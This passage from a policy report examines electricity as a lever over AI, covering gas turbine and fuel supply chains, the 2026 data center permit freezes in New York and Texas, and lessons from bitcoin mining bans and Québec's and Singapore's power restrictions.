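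High prices are already bringing in other suppliers. Italy's Ansaldo Energia has returned to the American market (Patel, 2026, *Ansaldo Returns to U.S. Gas Turbine Market*). South Korea's Doosan Enerbility made its first large turbine in 2019 and won its first export order in 2025, for two 380-megawatt machines. It promised to deliver them to an American technology firm by the end of 2026 (Yonhap, 2025). By March 2026, it had sold 12 turbines to American customers (Asia Business Daily, *Doosan Enerbility Secures Additional Gas Turbine Export to US*). Deliveries under the latest contract start only in 2029, so the alternative suppliers' order books are filling up too.

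### China's own turbines

Chinese manufacturers long relied on foreign designs, often through joint ventures whose terms restricted exports. They have recently begun to build large turbines of their own. The first commercial 300-megawatt-class turbine made entirely with Chinese parts entered service in December 2025, according to World Energy (2025). Shu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Independent Development of China's 300-Megawatt F-Class Heavy-Duty Gas Turbine*, report that their program had to master about 100 critical technologies, including heat-resistant alloys and turbine blade cooling. Their prototype met its targets for power, efficiency and emissions, but its first reliability test lasted only 1,000 hours, or about six weeks.

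China's turbine exports are at an earlier stage. In August 2026, a 50-megawatt turbine left Sichuan for Kazakhstan to fill the first overseas order for a Chinese-designed machine of its class (CPNN's *China exports first homegrown F-class heavy-duty gas turbine*). Jiang reports in *Global gas turbine capacity shifts toward China as demand surges* that Chinese turbines still trail the best foreign ones in efficiency and operating hours, and that certification abroad can take more than a year. An AI company could accept lower efficiency because fuel is a small part of its costs. Poor reliability would be a bigger problem, though spare turbines would help.

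An embargo would have little effect on Chinese AI even if China could not make any large gas turbines. Luckow puts gas at only 3.2 percent of China's electricity generation in 2025. China gets most of its power from coal, hydropower, wind and solar, using equipment it makes itself.

China could also retaliate. Jiang reports that Chinese firms now supply parts to GE, Siemens and Mitsubishi. The heat-resistant coatings on turbine blades contain yttrium, a rare earth, and BloombergNEF lists rare earths among the industry's supply concerns. The IMF estimates that China does 80 to 90 percent of the world's rare earth refining.

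### Substitutes and transformers

Smaller turbines are not always easier to get. Some of the units xAI used in Southaven derive from aircraft engines, and the market for these is more concentrated than the market for large turbines. Two American companies, GE Vernova and Baker Hughes, had about 85 percent of it in 2024, using engines from GE Aerospace (Turbomachinery Magazine's *Gas Turbine Market Report*). BloombergNEF expects production to grow by 39 percent by 2030, but manufacturers must compete with the aerospace and defense industries for parts.

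Developers who cannot get turbines can buy piston engines, fuel cells, or solar panels and batteries. An American embargo would have little effect on the panels and batteries, because China makes more than 80 percent of the world's solar panels and over three-quarters of its lithium-ion batteries.

| Equipment | Concentration | Where the main suppliers are |
|---|---|---|
| Large gas turbines | Three makers with two-thirds of capacity | United States, Germany, Japan |
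| Turbines derived from aircraft engines | Two makers with about 85 percent of the market | United States |
| Piston engines | Many makers | United States, Europe |
| Fuel cells | A few makers, led by Bloom Energy | United States |
| Solar panels and batteries | Many makers, mostly in one country | China |
| Large transformers | Several makers | Europe, Japan, South Korea, China |

No country or group of allies controls the equipment and fuel for every kind of power generation. If the United States and its allies withheld turbines, the target could buy Chinese solar panels and batteries. If China withheld those, American developers could use gas. China also has less leverage from solar than its market share suggests, because a panel works for 25 years or more without further supplies. An embargo would slow new construction, but existing solar farms would keep running.

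Transformers are harder to avoid, because almost any site that takes power from a high-voltage line needs them to lower the voltage. Buyers commonly wait two to four years for the largest ones, but manufacturers are expanding. Siemens Energy, for example, plans to increase its transformer capacity by 50 percent by 2030 (Penrod, 2026, *Siemens’ gas turbine backlog nears 70 GW as company expands manufacturing*). Suppliers are also in too many countries for one government to block sales, and China makes its own transformers.

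### Fuel as a lever

Unlike equipment, fuel must be supplied steadily, so cutting it off can in principle shut down a data center that already has all its chips and turbines. How well this works depends on the type of fuel and how much of it the country has stored.

| Fuel | Who can cut it off | How soon it runs short | Typical storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline gas | Supplier, transit country or pipeline company | Hours at a site with one pipeline | Almost none on site, weeks to months underground |
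| Shipped gas | Exporter, or a navy that blocks the route | Days to weeks | About 11 days to several weeks |
| Diesel | Local authorities, but no single foreign supplier | One to three days | One to three days on site, months in national reserves |
| Enriched uranium | Russia, for countries that buy from it | A year or more | 18 to 24 months in a reactor between refuelings |

Pipeline gas gives a supplier the fastest control because few sites store any. Russia supplied more than 40 percent of the EU's gas imports in 2021 and cut off most of that supply in 2022. European countries drew on underground storage, used less gas and imported more by ship. Prices reached record levels, but the electricity supply held up. An AI company could have afforded those prices more easily than most of the factories that had to close.

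Abu Dhabi's planned campus could face a similar risk. The UAE gets part of its gas through an undersea pipeline from Qatar, so Qatar could reduce the supply within hours. But Qatar kept the gas flowing in 2017, when the UAE joined a blockade against it.

Liquefied natural gas (LNG) is gas that exporters cool into a liquid for shipping. One large tanker holds enough to run a one-gigawatt campus for about 25 days. Importers can switch to other exporters, mainly the United States, Qatar and Australia, but only if those have cargoes to spare. Taiwan is especially exposed because it makes more than 40 percent of its electricity from LNG and its law requires importers to store only about 11 days' supply. A blockade could therefore stop TSMC's factories within weeks, and losing their chips would affect AI far more than losing Taiwan's data centers.

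Diesel is useful for short outages but impractical for running a large campus. A one-gigawatt site would burn about 6 million liters a day, which is around 180 tanker truckloads. Local police could easily stop those trucks, but a foreign government would have trouble cutting off the fuel, since refineries all over the world make it and most rich countries keep oil reserves.

Among turbines and fuels, enriched uranium comes closest to chips in how concentrated its supply is. Four companies own almost all of the world's enrichment capacity, and Russia's Rosatom has more than 40 percent of it. But a reactor refuels only every 18 to 24 months, and its owner usually orders the fuel years ahead. The United States banned imports of Russian enriched uranium in 2024 but allowed waivers through 2027 to give American companies time to find other suppliers. An embargo on enriched uranium would take a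 year or more to affect a data center, which could probably switch to grid power from other plants.

### The war on Iran

The US-Israeli war on Iran, which began in February 2026, showed that gas importers in Asia and Europe are exposed to fuel shocks. Before the war, about a fifth of the world's shipped gas passed through the Strait of Hormuz, most of it from Qatar to Asia. S&P Global says the war raised fears about energy security, particularly in Europe, which had bought more Middle Eastern gas since Russia invaded Ukraine. S&P Global does not mention any data center losing power. Gulf governments seem to have reacted by ordering more turbines, for plants due after 2030.

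Most AI chips are in the United States and China, where a closed strait would not cut off the electricity. The United States produces more gas than it uses, and China burns little gas for power. Data centers in Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and parts of Europe are more exposed, but their grids also use coal, nuclear or renewable energy, and governments that had to ration electricity could choose to protect data centers. The war therefore raises costs and risks for AI in importing countries, but gives little reason to think a fuel embargo could stop AI.

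### How turbines compare with chips

Turbine buyers have more alternatives than chip buyers, although turbines and new chip factories both involve waits of several years. If all three large turbine makers refuse a customer, it can still turn to 23 smaller ones or generate electricity without turbines, whereas TSMC's customers have no comparable supplier.

New competitors also catch up faster in turbines than in chipmaking. Doosan went from its first large turbine to its first export in six years, and China now has large turbines of its own in service. China has spent heavily on chipmaking too, but its best factories remain well behind TSMC's. Some steps in making turbines are difficult, such as casting each blade as a single crystal of metal to withstand the heat, but Shu and colleagues report that Chinese factories can already make large blades in batches.

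An embargo on turbines would also not be independent of chip controls, though independence is why some people in AI safety are attracted to controlling electricity. The Commerce Department, which administers chip controls, would probably administer the embargo too, and would need help from some of the same allies. If those allies stopped cooperating, both controls could fail.

Such an embargo is most likely to matter in the Gulf states. Saudi Arabia orders more gas turbines than any country except the United States, according to S&P Global, and the region has no large turbine maker of its own. But Luckow puts the Middle East's existing gas capacity at 385 gigawatts, so a five-gigawatt AI campus would need only about 1.3 percent of it. A Gulf government could power the campus by reassigning existing plants and covering some of the shortfall with Chinese solar panels, but it has no comparable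 reserve of AI chips.

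## Texas and New York: the 2026 freezes on data center permits

In the summer of 2026, New York and Texas made data center developers wait for approvals, whereas Mississippi's officials had helped xAI build its power plant. New York paused environmental permits for large data centers in July. Texas, which had offered the industry tax breaks since 2015, stopped approving grid connections in August and environmental permits in September. Both governors were responding to worries about electricity bills, water and the grid, not trying to slow down AI, but a government that wanted to slow it down would have to withhold the same approvals.

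### New York's Executive Order 62

On July 14, 2026, New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed Executive Order 62, which directs the state's Department of Environmental Conservation to stop processing certain discretionary permits (those officials may grant or refuse on their merits) for data centers that use, or could use, 50 megawatts or more. DWT's *Key Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting Pause* (2026), a law firm's guide to the order, lists air, water, wetlands and stormwater permits among them. The threshold is low enough to cover any single site that could train a leading model. Fifty megawatts would run only about 25,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, and the largest training runs of 2025 needed at least 100 megawatts.

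Because the pause covers air permits, a developer that can't wait for the grid would have trouble following xAI's example and building a gas plant instead. The order does not apply to local permits, so a project that needs only a town's approval can go ahead. Few large sites are likely to qualify, since backup diesel generators and big construction sites usually need state permits. The state will also still issue permits for applications it had already deemed complete.

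The order exempts data centers used mainly for manufacturing, research, education or medical care. These exemptions make sense in an order about bills and water. A rule against dangerous AI could hardly exempt research, because an AI company could describe training a new model as research.

The pause lasts until the state's Department of Public Service finishes a study of the industry's environmental effects. Hochul promised in her announcement, carried in WebWire's *First Statewide Moratorium on New Hyperscale Data Centers*, that the study would take no more than a year, but the order sets no deadline. The department must also hold a technical conference on connecting large users by the end of 2026 and publish its proposals by February 12, 2027.

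DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026) notes that nearly 12 gigawatts of data center requests were waiting in New York's grid queue in May, more than 8 of which had arrived in 2025. If developers built all 12, which is very unlikely, New York would account for about 15 percent of the 80 gigawatts of data centers that could open across the country by 2030.

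In June, New York's legislature passed a bill that went further, with a one-year pause on permits for sites above 20 megawatts (New York State Senate, *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Passes Data Center Moratorium*). The bill would also have set renewable energy targets and new electricity rates for large data centers. Hochul issued her order instead of acting on the bill, according to Hodgson Russ' *Governor Hochul Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium in the U.S*.

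### The queue in Texas

The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) runs the grid that serves about 90 percent of the state. Latitude Media's *ERCOT's large load queue has nearly quadrupled in a single year* reports that large users had asked ERCOT for 63 gigawatts at the end of 2024 and 226 gigawatts by November 2025. By summer 2026 the total was 474 gigawatts, more than five times the grid's record demand. In a letter to his regulators, Governor Greg Abbott (2026) attributed about 90 percent of the requests to data centers.

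Most of these data centers will never exist. Ninety percent of 474 gigawatts is about 427 gigawatts, more than five times what the whole country might open by 2030. An ERCOT official told the board that more than 300 of the 438 gigawatts then in the queue had no engineering studies, according to New Project Media's *ERCOT large-load requests climb to 438 GW*. Some applicants had not confirmed where they would connect. In its operating report for June, ERCOT (2026) said it had cleared only 8.9 gigawatts of large users to switch on, and that those users had drawn about 4 gigawatts at their individual peaks, which is less than 1 percent of what developers had requested.

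ERCOT responded with new rules, which became final on June 18. Instead of studying requests one at a time, it would study them in groups and divide the available power among the projects in each group. Developers were eager to join the first group, called Batch Zero, because its members could get most of the power available on the grid until 2032, while later applicants might have to wait years for new transmission lines (Webb, 2026, *Texas governor puts data center grid approvals on hold*).

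This process comes close to turning scarce power into a means of control over AI, because ERCOT alone would decide who gets the next several gigawatts. But ERCOT planned to choose projects by how far their studies had advanced, and it has no mandate to ask what they will compute.

### Abbott's two holds

In November 2025, Governor Abbott called Texas the "epicenter of AI development." By June 2026, with rural communities fighting data centers and an election approaching, he was ordering regulators to make the industry pay for its own grid infrastructure (Office of the Texas Governor, *Governor Abbott Directs PUC And ERCOT To Shield Texans*, 2026). The chair of the Public Utility Commission replied in July that the legislature should give the agencies more authority.

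On August 3, Abbott told the commission and ERCOT to audit every data center seeking a grid connection before approving any more. Foley's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026) points out that the hold covered all data centers in the queue, regardless of size or whether they ran AI or mined cryptocurrency. ERCOT postponed Batch Zero four days before it had planned to tell developers whether they qualified. KERA News' *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals* (2026) estimated that about 300 large data centers could face delays but many others fell outside the order. The Texas Tribune reported that Sid Miller, the state's Republican agriculture commissioner, called the order "all hat and no cattle" and wanted a law instead.

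The August hold did not cover developers with their own gas plants, because they did not need ERCOT's approval. On September 21, Abbott directed the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality (TCEQ) to issue no permits to data center projects until ERCOT and the Texas Water Development Board had completed their audits (Cobler, 2026, *Texas pauses environmental permit approval for data centers*). TCEQ permits air pollution from gas plants and diesel generators, as well as stormwater runoff from construction sites. The pause therefore covered off-grid gas plants, and Texas had now closed both main routes to power, at least on paper.

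### Thirty-five permitting actions

Two advocacy groups, FracTracker and Public Citizen, soon searched TCEQ's records and found 35 actions on data center projects after Abbott's order. The agency had fast-tracked 14 permits or assigned engineers to them, approved stormwater coverage for 11, certified emissions estimates for seven and issued public notices for three (Baddour, 2026, *Texas Continued Permitting Data Centers After Abbott's Pause, Report Finds*). Many of the actions involved gas plants for data centers.

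Abbott's press secretary replied that the pause applied to approving permits, not to processing them, and that "no permits have been approved." TCEQ's interim director wrote that his staff were screening applications and pausing any that the order covered. The press secretary's defense holds for the 24 actions that only advanced paperwork, but not for the 11 stormwater approvals, which let a developer start clearing land. A day later, an agency spokesman said that TCEQ had suspended the stormwater permits, according to *Watchdog group criticizes TCEQ for advancing data center permits* (Foxhall, 2026). *Greg Abbott lifts Texas data center pause after Gina Hinojosa win* (Mesa, 2026) reports that the agency eventually suspended 17 construction approvals.

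The apparent cause was TCEQ's electronic system, which approved stormwater applications automatically. The agency had to shut the system down and require paper forms so that staff could check each application. Any government that used permits to control AI would face the same problem on a larger scale. Officials would have to work out which warehouses and power plants were for data centers, and some developers would have good reason not to tell them.

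### How the Texas pause ended

Abbott lost the election on November 3 to Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat who had predicted he would lift the pause as soon as the vote was over. His office wrote to TCEQ on November 13, and the agency was issuing permits again by November 16. The stated reason was that ERCOT had finished gathering information on how data centers affect their neighbors. The Gilmer Mirror's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* (2026) notes that those effects were only one of the subjects Abbott had asked about. ERCOT plans to report its full findings on December 10, and the utility commission plans to discuss them a week later.

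One of the first approvals was an air permit for a gas plant at SpaceX's proposed $24 billion data center in South Texas. The plant will have 35 turbines and produce about 750 megawatts.

| | New York | Texas grid connections | Texas environmental permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | July 14 | August 3 | September 21 |
| Projects covered | 50 megawatts or more, with exemptions | Every data center in ERCOT's queue | All data center projects |
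| On-site gas plants | Covered if they need a discretionary permit | Not covered | Covered |
| Status in early December | In force | Apparently in force until the audit ends | Over by November 16 |

For less than eight weeks, developers in Texas could get neither grid approval nor an air permit for their own gas plants. Air permits have been available again since mid-November, while grid approvals still seem to be waiting for the audit. The hold on grid approvals was meant to protect the grid, but it gives developers another reason to build their own plants instead of connecting to it.

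Hinojosa has promised a moratorium on new permits until the legislature passes protections for residents. She takes office on January 19, 2027, and can replace Abbott's directives that day. New laws will take longer, because bills that pass in the spring generally take effect in September. She wants developers to prove that households won't pay more for power or water, and she would ban the nondisclosure agreements that often keep local projects secret. Since winning, she has told CNN, "It is not that I hate data centers," in an effort to reassure business.

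### The power to disconnect

Both freezes apply to new construction and expansion. Senate Bill 6, the 2025 Texas law on emergency cutoffs, gives the state some power over data centers after they open. Compute Law Blog notes that the utility commission may lower the law's 75-megawatt threshold.

Under the law, ERCOT can tell large customers with backup generators to start them or reduce their demand when the grid is close to running short. If the shortage forces utilities to black out some customers, they can disconnect the large sites remotely, using equipment installed before the sites opened. The remote disconnection requirement applies only to customers that connect after 2025, so it probably doesn't cover most of the 4 gigawatts that were running in June.

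Few American laws come closer than this one to an off switch for a data center, but ERCOT can use it only to keep power flowing to other customers. A site that receives the order can switch to diesel generators and keep computing for a day or more. A legislature that wanted to shut down a dangerous AI system could widen the legal grounds fairly easily, since the disconnection equipment would already be in place, but it would still need a way to stop the generators.

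### Local votes

Towns and counties have gone further than most states. In June, San Marcos became the first Texas city with a data center moratorium. On November 3, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centers. According to a Ballotpedia count cited by Mesa, 40 went against development or in favor of restrictions. The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota.

The count somewhat overstates the opposition, because such measures tend to reach the ballot where residents have already organized against a project. But other evidence also suggests widespread opposition. In a Gallup survey in March, seven in ten Americans opposed an AI data center in their area. In an NBC exit poll, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a major or crucial factor in their vote for Congress. Georgia elected a governor who had campaigned for a statewide pause.

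With forty refusals spread over ten states, developers can still apply in thousands of places, but they will have fewer options if each new proposal provokes the same reaction.

### Possible legal challenges

Neither state's freeze seems to have led to a court ruling by early December. DWT describes several grounds on which a developer could challenge New York's order. The governor may lack the authority to suspend permits by executive action, or the order may amount to a new regulation issued without the required procedure. A company that has already spent heavily on a site could claim vested rights, meaning that the state can't change the rules once a project is far enough along. Developers could also object that the state treats similar projects differently depending on when their paperwork was complete.

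A developer might also argue that the state has taken its property without compensation. The US Supreme Court made that argument harder to win in 2002, when it held in *Tahoe-Sierra* that a 32-month building moratorium around Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking. But the court also suggested that judges should be especially skeptical of moratoria lasting more than a year. New York's promise to finish within a year therefore gives it some protection against such a claim, and an open-ended freeze on AI construction would be more vulnerable.

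Suing may not be worth it in any case. A lawsuit could easily last longer than the pause, and the developer would be suing the officials who will later decide on its permits.

### Federal efforts to speed up construction

Federal policy has mostly encouraged data center construction, although a bill in Congress proposes a national moratorium. President Trump's executive order of July 2025 told agencies to speed up environmental reviews for data centers that need more than 100 megawatts and to make federal land available for them. That October, the Energy Secretary asked the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate transmission, to take charge of connecting users above 20 megawatts and to give faster treatment to those that agree to curtailment. FERC has since issued an order on large users, and in June 2026 it approved an expedited connection track in PJM, according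 to Interconnection.fyi's *Amazon Goes Nuclear in ERCOT, Virginia Weighs Overhaul to Transmission Funding*.

These measures can shorten federal reviews and change the rules for interstate grids, but they can't make New York issue a stormwater permit. State agencies grant most air permits, even those that federal law requires, and local governments control land use. FERC also has little authority over ERCOT, because the Texas grid is largely separate from the grids in the rest of the country. Trump criticized Hochul's order, but New York kept it in place.

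A federal government that wanted to restrain AI would face the same division of powers. It could refuse federal land and slow the grid connections that FERC oversees. It would need a new law from Congress to stop construction in a state that welcomed data centers.

### A lever built for other purposes

The freezes took effect quickly. Hochul's order applied from the day she signed it, and ERCOT postponed Batch Zero on the day of Abbott's letter. By comparison, the lawsuit over xAI's turbines had not stopped them after more than six months. But a governor can end a pause as easily as impose one, and Abbott ended his environmental pause within two weeks of losing an election. A developer that expects a pause to be lifted can prepare its next application while it waits.

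In his August letter, Abbott asks whether data centers pay their own way, bring their own power and water, and respect their neighbors. He does not mention artificial intelligence. An AI company can meet all of these demands by spending money. Because electricity is a small part of its costs, it could pay well above the normal rate, fund new power lines, recycle its water, and still train any model it wanted. New York is considering similar terms that would make data centers pay more for power or supply their own. People who want to slow AI down have powerful allies in this movement, but those allies may be satisfied once their bills stop rising.

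The Texas audit may be more useful for overseeing AI than the pause. Each project must report who owns and controls it, how much power it will use, and whether it plans to generate its own. Some data centers had failed to comply with an earlier state survey of their water and power use. This time Abbott threatened to deny a connection to those that didn't comply, and by November 5 ERCOT had answers from 433 of 465 projects. An AI regulator would want much of the same information, along with the number of chips and the names of the customers who will use them. A state could add those questions to the form without stopping any construction.

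### Delayed, canceled or moved

So far, there is evidence that the freezes have delayed projects. The pause held up the SpaceX project by about two months at most, and the project got its air permit within weeks of the pause ending. Batch Zero has lost more time. If ERCOT restarts it right after the commission's December 17 meeting, it will have lost about four and a half months, and developers who expected to know their share of power by spring 2027 will probably have to wait longer. Mesa, Webb and Foxhall name no developer that canceled a project or moved it to another state because of the freezes.

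These delays also do less harm than they would at a finished campus, because a developer waiting for permission to clear land has usually not bought its chips. It loses time and perhaps a customer. Some delays could still become cancellations if a tenant or lender withdraws, and the law firm Troutman advised companies with Texas projects to check the termination and force majeure clauses in their contracts.

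The August hold may even benefit serious developers, whose projects could connect sooner if the audit removes speculative ones from the queue. Executives at Sempra, the parent company of the Texas utility Oncor, supported the hold although Oncor had nearly 300 gigawatts of requests in its pipeline, according to *Oncor weighs impact of Texas data center freeze* (Penrod, 2026). They wanted rules that would survive growing public opposition.

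New York's pause is a better test of whether developers will move, because it will probably last much longer than Texas's eight weeks. The pause is less than five months old, and large projects take years to plan, so most of its effects would not be visible yet. A developer that can't build in New York can apply in Pennsylvania or Ohio under the same federal laws and serve many of the same customers. A year may be long enough to make moving worthwhile, as it was for some companies when Singapore stopped approving data centers in 2019.

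## Bitcoin mining bans and Singapore's data center pause

The freezes in New York and Texas are too recent to show where blocked computing goes, but some older policies, none of them meant to restrain AI, have had years to show their effects. China ordered power companies to stop supplying bitcoin miners in 2021, and Kazakhstan cut off its miners the following winter. Québec kept its miners but set special terms for their electricity. Singapore stopped approving new data centers from 2019 until early 2022.

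Bitcoin miners use specialized computers called rigs. The *Cambridge Digital Mining Industry Report*, by Neumueller, Pieters and colleagues, describes mining as a race to solve cryptographic puzzles. Winners earn new bitcoin, so a miner gains by running as many rigs as the power supply allows. Rigs need little except electricity, cooling and a modest internet connection, so their owners can truck them to wherever power is cheap.

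### China's share before and after the ban

The industry measures mining by hashrate, the number of guesses that machines make at the puzzles each second. Anyone can estimate the world total from bitcoin's public records, but locating the machines is harder. The University of Cambridge's index uses location data from mining pools, which are groups of miners who combine their work and share the rewards.

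Chinese bitcoin miners were used to moving within the country for cheap electricity. Rauchs (2021), in *New data reveals timeline of China's bitcoin mining exodus*, found that Sichuan's share of the country's mining rose from 15 to 61 percent during the rainy season of 2020, when hydropower was cheap. Coal-powered Xinjiang's share fell from 55 to 10 percent. China's share of world mining was already shrinking, from 75.5 percent in September 2019 to 46 percent in April 2021.

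In June 2021, a notice in Sichuan reportedly gave power companies a few days to stop supplying miners (Hong Kong Free Press, *Bitcoin dives as China widens crackdown on crypto mining*, 2021). Other provinces took similar action, and Bitcoin's global hashrate fell by 38 percent in a month. Mining drew about 10 gigawatts worldwide on average that year, so the ban probably switched off around 4 gigawatts, about as much as four of the largest AI campuses now under construction would draw.

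Bitcoin mining worldwide recovered within six months. It fell to a low of 57 exahashes per second (an exahash is a billion billion guesses) on June 27 and was back to 194 by December 21, close to its level before the ban. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) reports that it had set a record of 248 by February 2022.

| Share of world hashrate | April 2021 | August 2021 | January 2022 | Mid-2026 |
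|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 46% | 0% (declared) | 21% | 12% |
| United States | 17% | 35% | 38% | 37% |
| Kazakhstan | 8% | 18% | 13% | 2% |
| Russia | 7% | 11% | 5% | 17% |

The first three columns come from Cambridge and the last from the mining data service Hashrate Index, which uses a different method. Not all of the recovery came from machines moved out of China. Some large companies left their old rigs in Asian warehouses and ordered new ones for delivery abroad. The American firm Foundry, however, helped bring more than $400 million worth of equipment from China to North America.

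The zero in the table is almost certainly wrong. Cambridge's data show Chinese mining jumping from nothing to 30 exahashes in September 2021, and nobody could have built that much hidden capacity in a month. The Cambridge researchers think it more likely that many miners never stopped, but used foreign proxy servers over the summer to hide their locations. This also distorted the figures for other countries. *Geographic shift* (Rauchs 2021) puts Ireland and Germany together at 9 percent of world mining in August, but reports little or no evidence of real growth there.

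Covert mining continued in China even though the central government's ban was still in force. Hashrate Index's *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (2025) put the country's share of global Bitcoin mining at 14.1 percent late that year, while another data firm, CryptoQuant, estimated 15 to 20 percent. Miners told Reuters (2025) that they were using electricity in Xinjiang that the region couldn't send elsewhere, and that new projects were under construction. An equipment maker's employee also said some local governments had built too many data centers and had spare power and computers. Some local officials therefore had reasons to overlook the ban.

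Another crackdown followed in Xinjiang in December 2025. A former mining executive claimed that it had cut world hashrate by 100 exahashes per second, but TheEnergyMag's *Bitcoin Network Shrugs off China Crackdown* (2025) put the effect closer to 20. *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (Philpot, 2026) estimated that China still had 115 exahashes per second, or 12.2 percent of the world total, in mid-2026.

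If the machines mining in China use 20 joules per trillion guesses, which is fairly typical, they draw about 2.3 gigawatts. By that rough measure, the ban has cut the electricity used for mining in China by a little less than half. The ban looks more effective when compared with what might have happened without it. At its April 2021 share of world mining, China would now have about 430 exahashes per second instead of 115. World mining has grown several times over since then, so the ban mostly affected where miners worked.

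### How officials found miners

In September 2021, eleven Chinese authorities issued a joint notice that made the crackdown national policy. It barred power producers, especially small hydropower stations, from supplying miners through the grid or private lines. It also called for higher electricity prices for miners and banned mining disguised as data center work, according to China Justice Observer's *China Regulates Virtual Currency "Mining" Activities* (2021). Beijing began judging local governments' energy-saving performance partly by whether they stopped new mining projects, according to Xinhua's *China to tighten clampdown on virtual currency mining* (2021).

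To find miners, the state electricity company searched for homes and businesses with abnormal power use, and state telecom companies searched for internet addresses in contact with mining pools, whose own addresses were well known. The Block's *China’s escalated crypto mining crackdown sparks a new round* (2021) describes telecom companies phoning suspected miners and then sending staff to inspect the premises.

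The internet records could reveal very small operations. Jiangsu province found about 4,500 addresses linked to mining, a fifth of them at public institutions, according to Bloomberg's *Hundreds of banned crypto miners were using electricity at China’s state firms* (2021). Together they used 260,000 kilowatt-hours a day, an average draw of about 11 megawatts. That is 2.4 kilowatts per address, about as much as an electric kettle.

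Shanghai made data center operators responsible for some of the enforcement of its mining ban. A 2022 order from the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization required them to check their own sites and their customers for mining, and to sign a pledge not to take part. Operators that broke the pledge faced higher electricity prices and a mark on their public credit record. An AI regulator could ask operators for a similar pledge, and they would be much better placed than the utility to know what their customers were doing.

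Internet records would be less useful for finding AI data centers than for finding Bitcoin mines. A mining rig has to keep reporting to a pool, so investigators who know the pool's address can trace the rigs that contact it. A data center that trains a model need not contact any such outside address, and the traffic from one that serves a model to users looks like ordinary web traffic. Investigators looking for AI would have to rely more on power records, which are most useful for finding large sites.

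### How miners hid

In December 2021, CNBC interviewed a miner in Sichuan whom it called Ben. He had spread 1,000 rigs around the country, plugging them into industrial power lines wherever his friends let him. Another 5,000 ran on hydropower at two sites of 12 and 8 megawatts. At one site, he had leased an entire off-grid power plant.

Ben's precautions didn't always work. China Telecom flagged suspicious activity at one site, and the report passed from the central government to local officials, who called the power plant. The plant's owner covered for him. Ben turned the rigs off for a few days, disguised his internet traffic better and started again. One of the foreign pools he worked with had helped him make a large mine look like five machines.

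Other miners made deals with factories that already used a lot of electricity, so that the rigs' demand would not stand out on the bill. Both methods depended on someone with a legitimate power supply agreeing to keep quiet. Officials who rely on power companies to report their customers should expect some companies to stay silent to keep the business.

Medium-sized miners did worst. One expert told CNBC that they were "100% screwed", because their power use was easy to spot and so many people were selling rigs that prices had collapsed. The largest companies had the money and contacts to leave, and the smallest could hide. By late 2021, Ben considered a site sizable if it used more than one megawatt. A leading AI training run needs at least a hundred times that, so a government as determined as China's was in the summer of 2021 would have little trouble finding one on its territory.

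### Kazakhstan runs short of power

Kazakhstan had cheap coal power and a long border with China. Its share of world Bitcoin mining rose from 1.4 percent in September 2019 to 18.1 percent by August 2021. Its hashrate peaked in October 2021 at 27 exahashes per second.

Repeated power failures began that autumn. Old coal plants that broke down were partly to blame, but miners had also added a large new load in a few months. The energy ministry believed unregistered miners were using about twice as much electricity as registered ones. The grid operator, KEGOC, rationed power to miners and then cut them off entirely for the last week of January 2022. The government also raised taxes on mining and began raiding unregistered sites.

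Kazakhstan's miners now run at about 15 exahashes per second, a little over half of the 2021 peak, although the world total has grown roughly sixfold since then. Philpot attributes the decline to years of power rationing, rules on where miners must sell their coins and a campaign against illegal operators. But the government recently changed course again with a decree that offers miners tax exemptions and provides for gas-powered mining.

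Kazakhstan turned against its new Bitcoin miners within about six months. People who argue that restrictions on power only move computing elsewhere usually assume that other places will keep welcoming it. If several countries restricted AI data centers at once, the remaining hosts would receive more of them and might reach their own limits sooner. But the United States took in far more mining than Kazakhstan did and is still the largest host, so one big country that stays open may be enough to absorb what the others turn away.

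### Québec's blockchain tariff

Québec limited the electricity available to new mining projects instead of expelling miners. In 2018, miners asked Hydro-Québec, the provincial utility, for far more cheap hydropower than it could spare. The province's energy regulator responded by reserving 300 megawatts for new projects and creating a separate class of customer, "cryptographic use applied to blockchains".

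The class covers any business that uses at least 50 kilowatts of equipment, or about 15 rigs, to mine for payment. Applicants must declare this use when they request a connection, and Hydro-Québec can refuse a request that is incomplete or incorrect. If a customer declares another use and the utility discovers mining within five years of switching on the power, the customer becomes liable for less favorable connection costs.

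Hydro-Québec can also require miners in the class, on two hours' notice, to cut their demand to 5 percent of their recent peak for up to 300 hours a year. A miner curtailed for all 300 hours would lose a little over 3 percent of its annual output, mostly on cold winter days when households need the power for heating.

An AI company could afford these terms. They would cost Epoch AI's one-gigawatt model campus about $280 million a year, less than half the cost of leaving it idle for a month. Ethan Vera, an executive at the mining services company Luxor, told Philpot that miners can power down instantly and that AI sites "can't yet do" the same. Vera's customers are miners, so he has an interest in the comparison, but AI services for the public do need to stay online. A training run is easier to stop, because two hours is plenty of time to save its progress and shut down.

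The declaration is the most important part of the tariff for oversight because it gives a utility a legal reason to ask what a computer is for. An equivalent for AI might distinguish training large models from ordinary cloud services, but the answers would be harder to check. An inspector can recognize bitcoin rigs on sight, and they can do nothing except mine. The same AI chips can train a model one day and serve customers the next, so the inspector would need the operator's records to know how they were used.

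Uses also change after a site opens. According to Philpot, publicly traded miners have announced more than $70 billion of contracts for AI and similar work, and some expect to earn most of their 2026 revenue from it. Miners already have the land and grid connections that AI developers need. If regulators checked how a site used its computers only when it connected to the grid, they would miss these conversions. Québec's five-year period for catching undeclared mining would cover some switches to mining, but not switches from mining to AI.

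Since 2023, customers in any industry have needed the Québec government's approval for new power connections of 5 megawatts or more. The minister decides who gets scarce power by weighing economic and environmental benefits and the grid's capacity.

### Singapore's pause and Johor's boom

Singapore is a small island with little room for power plants, and data centers were using about 7 percent of its electricity by 2020. The government stopped approving new data centers in 2019. It ended the pause in January 2022, but did not resume approving every project that met the building rules.

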